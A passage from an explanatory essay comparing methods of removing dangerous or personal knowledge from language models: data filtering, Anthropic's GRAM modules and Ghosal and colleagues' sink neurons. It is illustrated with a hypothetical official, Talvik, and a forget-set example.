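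The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when each possible answer was scored separately. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either. The models' general abilities did not visibly decline.

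The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt. When researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences held up when researchers both trained the model further and supplied an abstract. Similarly, a model that had never read about Talvik could find the articles through a web search and then advise against him, so testers should switch off any search tools when checking for leftover distrust.

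O'Brien and colleagues also considered why filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for toxicity. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise knowledge from a small share of documents, whereas general tendencies do not require that knowledge and can emerge without those documents. If so, filtering out the twenty articles should prevent distrust that depends on them, but it would do much less about a general suspicion of procurement officials, which a model could learn from thousands of unrelated texts.

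Filtering can also leave much of the targeted knowledge in place. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filtered model therefore kept two thirds of the advantage over guessing, (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25). Scores for harmless abilities did not fall significantly.

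A classifier's performance on artificial test documents may also not predict how well it filters real training data. The classifier that did best on artificial documents needed too much compute to run on all the training data, so Chen and colleagues used it only to recheck documents flagged by a less demanding one. Filtering with both classifiers slightly increased the models' harmful knowledge, while filtering with the less demanding one alone reduced it. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They did not measure how much of the lost ability further training could restore, leaving that to future work.

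Filtering works less well for skills that draw on general abilities. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training data and practice tasks of Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) but kept general coding skills. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still outperformed its predecessor. A model that is good at programming may be able to work out many attacks without having read about them, as a strong programmer can.

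### Parts that a company can switch off

A filtered model can't give the information to anyone, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to need it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), an alternative developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds a group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but only the virology neurons learn from it. Deleting those neurons removes most of what the model learned from virology papers.

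With four subjects, each switched on or off, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 different models. Deletion worked about as well as filtering at all seven sizes Anthropic tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleted material was also about as hard to relearn as filtered material, while a method that unlearned the material after training only suppressed it. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with what they knew. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its commercial models. Some dangerous abilities may overlap too much with general knowledge for any such method to separate them.

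GRAM requires engineers to choose the subjects before training, and nobody would have set aside neurons for Talvik. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided the training data far more finely. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a separate source. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. A pseudo-random generator used each article's title to pick 100 sinks, which were the only sinks active while the model trained on that article.

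Information that appears in only one article collects in the sinks because other articles interfere with them less. Every article changes the shared neurons, so later training tends to overwrite an isolated fact there. Any one sink is active for only 100/8,000, or 1.25%, of articles, so it learns the fact sooner. Once the sinks predict the fact correctly, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it. Information repeated in many articles builds up in the shared neurons instead.

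To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off that article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The effect closely matched retraining without the article, whereas gradient ascent and NPO damaged related knowledge about as quickly as knowledge of the target article. They also trained a model, treating the seven Harry Potter books as a single source. With the books' sinks off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, ten steps of further training undid unlearning with NPO.

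Switching off an article's sinks does not delete the information in them. Anyone with the weights and the article's title could select the same neurons and turn them back on. To prevent this, a company would have to set those neurons' weights to zero before releasing the model, which would also affect other articles. Each neuron in the pool is a sink for about 75,000 of the six million articles, but another article would lose on average only 1.25 of its 100 sinks per layer.

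Talvik's case also shows why sources are hard to define. If every news report had its own sinks, the bribe would appear in twenty sources, and the model might store it in the shared neurons as common knowledge, along with any distrust that all twenty reports encouraged. Switching off all twenty sets of sinks might then remove each journalist's wording but leave the bribe and the distrust. To prevent this, the engineer would have had to group the reports into one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that removal requests that do not match a predefined source remain an open problem.

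The table compares the five approaches. The model sizes are too different for a ranking.

| Approach | Model size | Effect on the targeted knowledge | Resistance to further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | Down to chance when answers were scored separately | Up to 10,000 steps |
| Chen and colleagues, filtering | Described only as medium | 33.7% → 30.8% (chance is 25%) | Left to future work |
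| Moonshot, filtering | About 3 trillion | 90.5% → 81.0% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, GRAM | Up to 5 billion | About the same as filtering | About the same as filtering |
| Ghosal and colleagues, sinks | 1 billion | About the same as retraining | About the same as retraining |

None of these studies measured how a model judges a person, so we don't know whether distrust of that person would stay in the same module or sinks as the facts behind it.

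### Facts and judgements that a model infers

A model can supply a fact without having read its source, as when it guesses from an author's surname that he was born in Kuwait City. Ghosal and colleagues took facts that appeared in only one article and used a version of TOFU's truth ratio to test whether a model retrained without that article still got them right. They classed a fact as unique if the retrained model got it wrong, and as inferred if the model still got it right, presumably with help from related articles. Switching off the article's sinks removed the unique facts but preserved the inferred ones, as retraining did.

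Judgements can probably arise in the same way, though the experiment did not test this. A model that was never trained on text about the bribe might still rate Talvik poorly because it associates procurement with corruption, or because the council minutes show that he approved an unusually expensive bid from Norbru. Suppose the model rates comparable officials at 65 on average, the retrained reference rates Talvik at 55, and the original model rates him at 22. Of the 43-point gap between him and his peers, 33 points come from the articles and should disappear. The other ten are an inferred judgement, which the retraining standard allows the unlearned model to keep.

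A tester could investigate those ten points by showing the reference model Talvik's biography twice, once with his name and once with an invented one. If the model gives both versions 55, it is probably judging the career the biography describes. If it gives the version with the invented name 65, it has learned something from other texts that it connects with Talvik's name. In the test with pairs of officials, inferred judgements should cancel out on average, because the coin toss makes bribe-taking unrelated to anything in the biographies.

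Talvik may object to the remaining ten points as much as to the other 33. He might have a legal argument, since the EDPB's Opinion covers inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred. But deleting the twenty articles, however thoroughly, would not remove those ten points. If the model's judgement comes from his career, an engineer would have to change how the model judges procurement officials in general. If it comes from other texts about him, the engineer would have to add those texts to the forget set.
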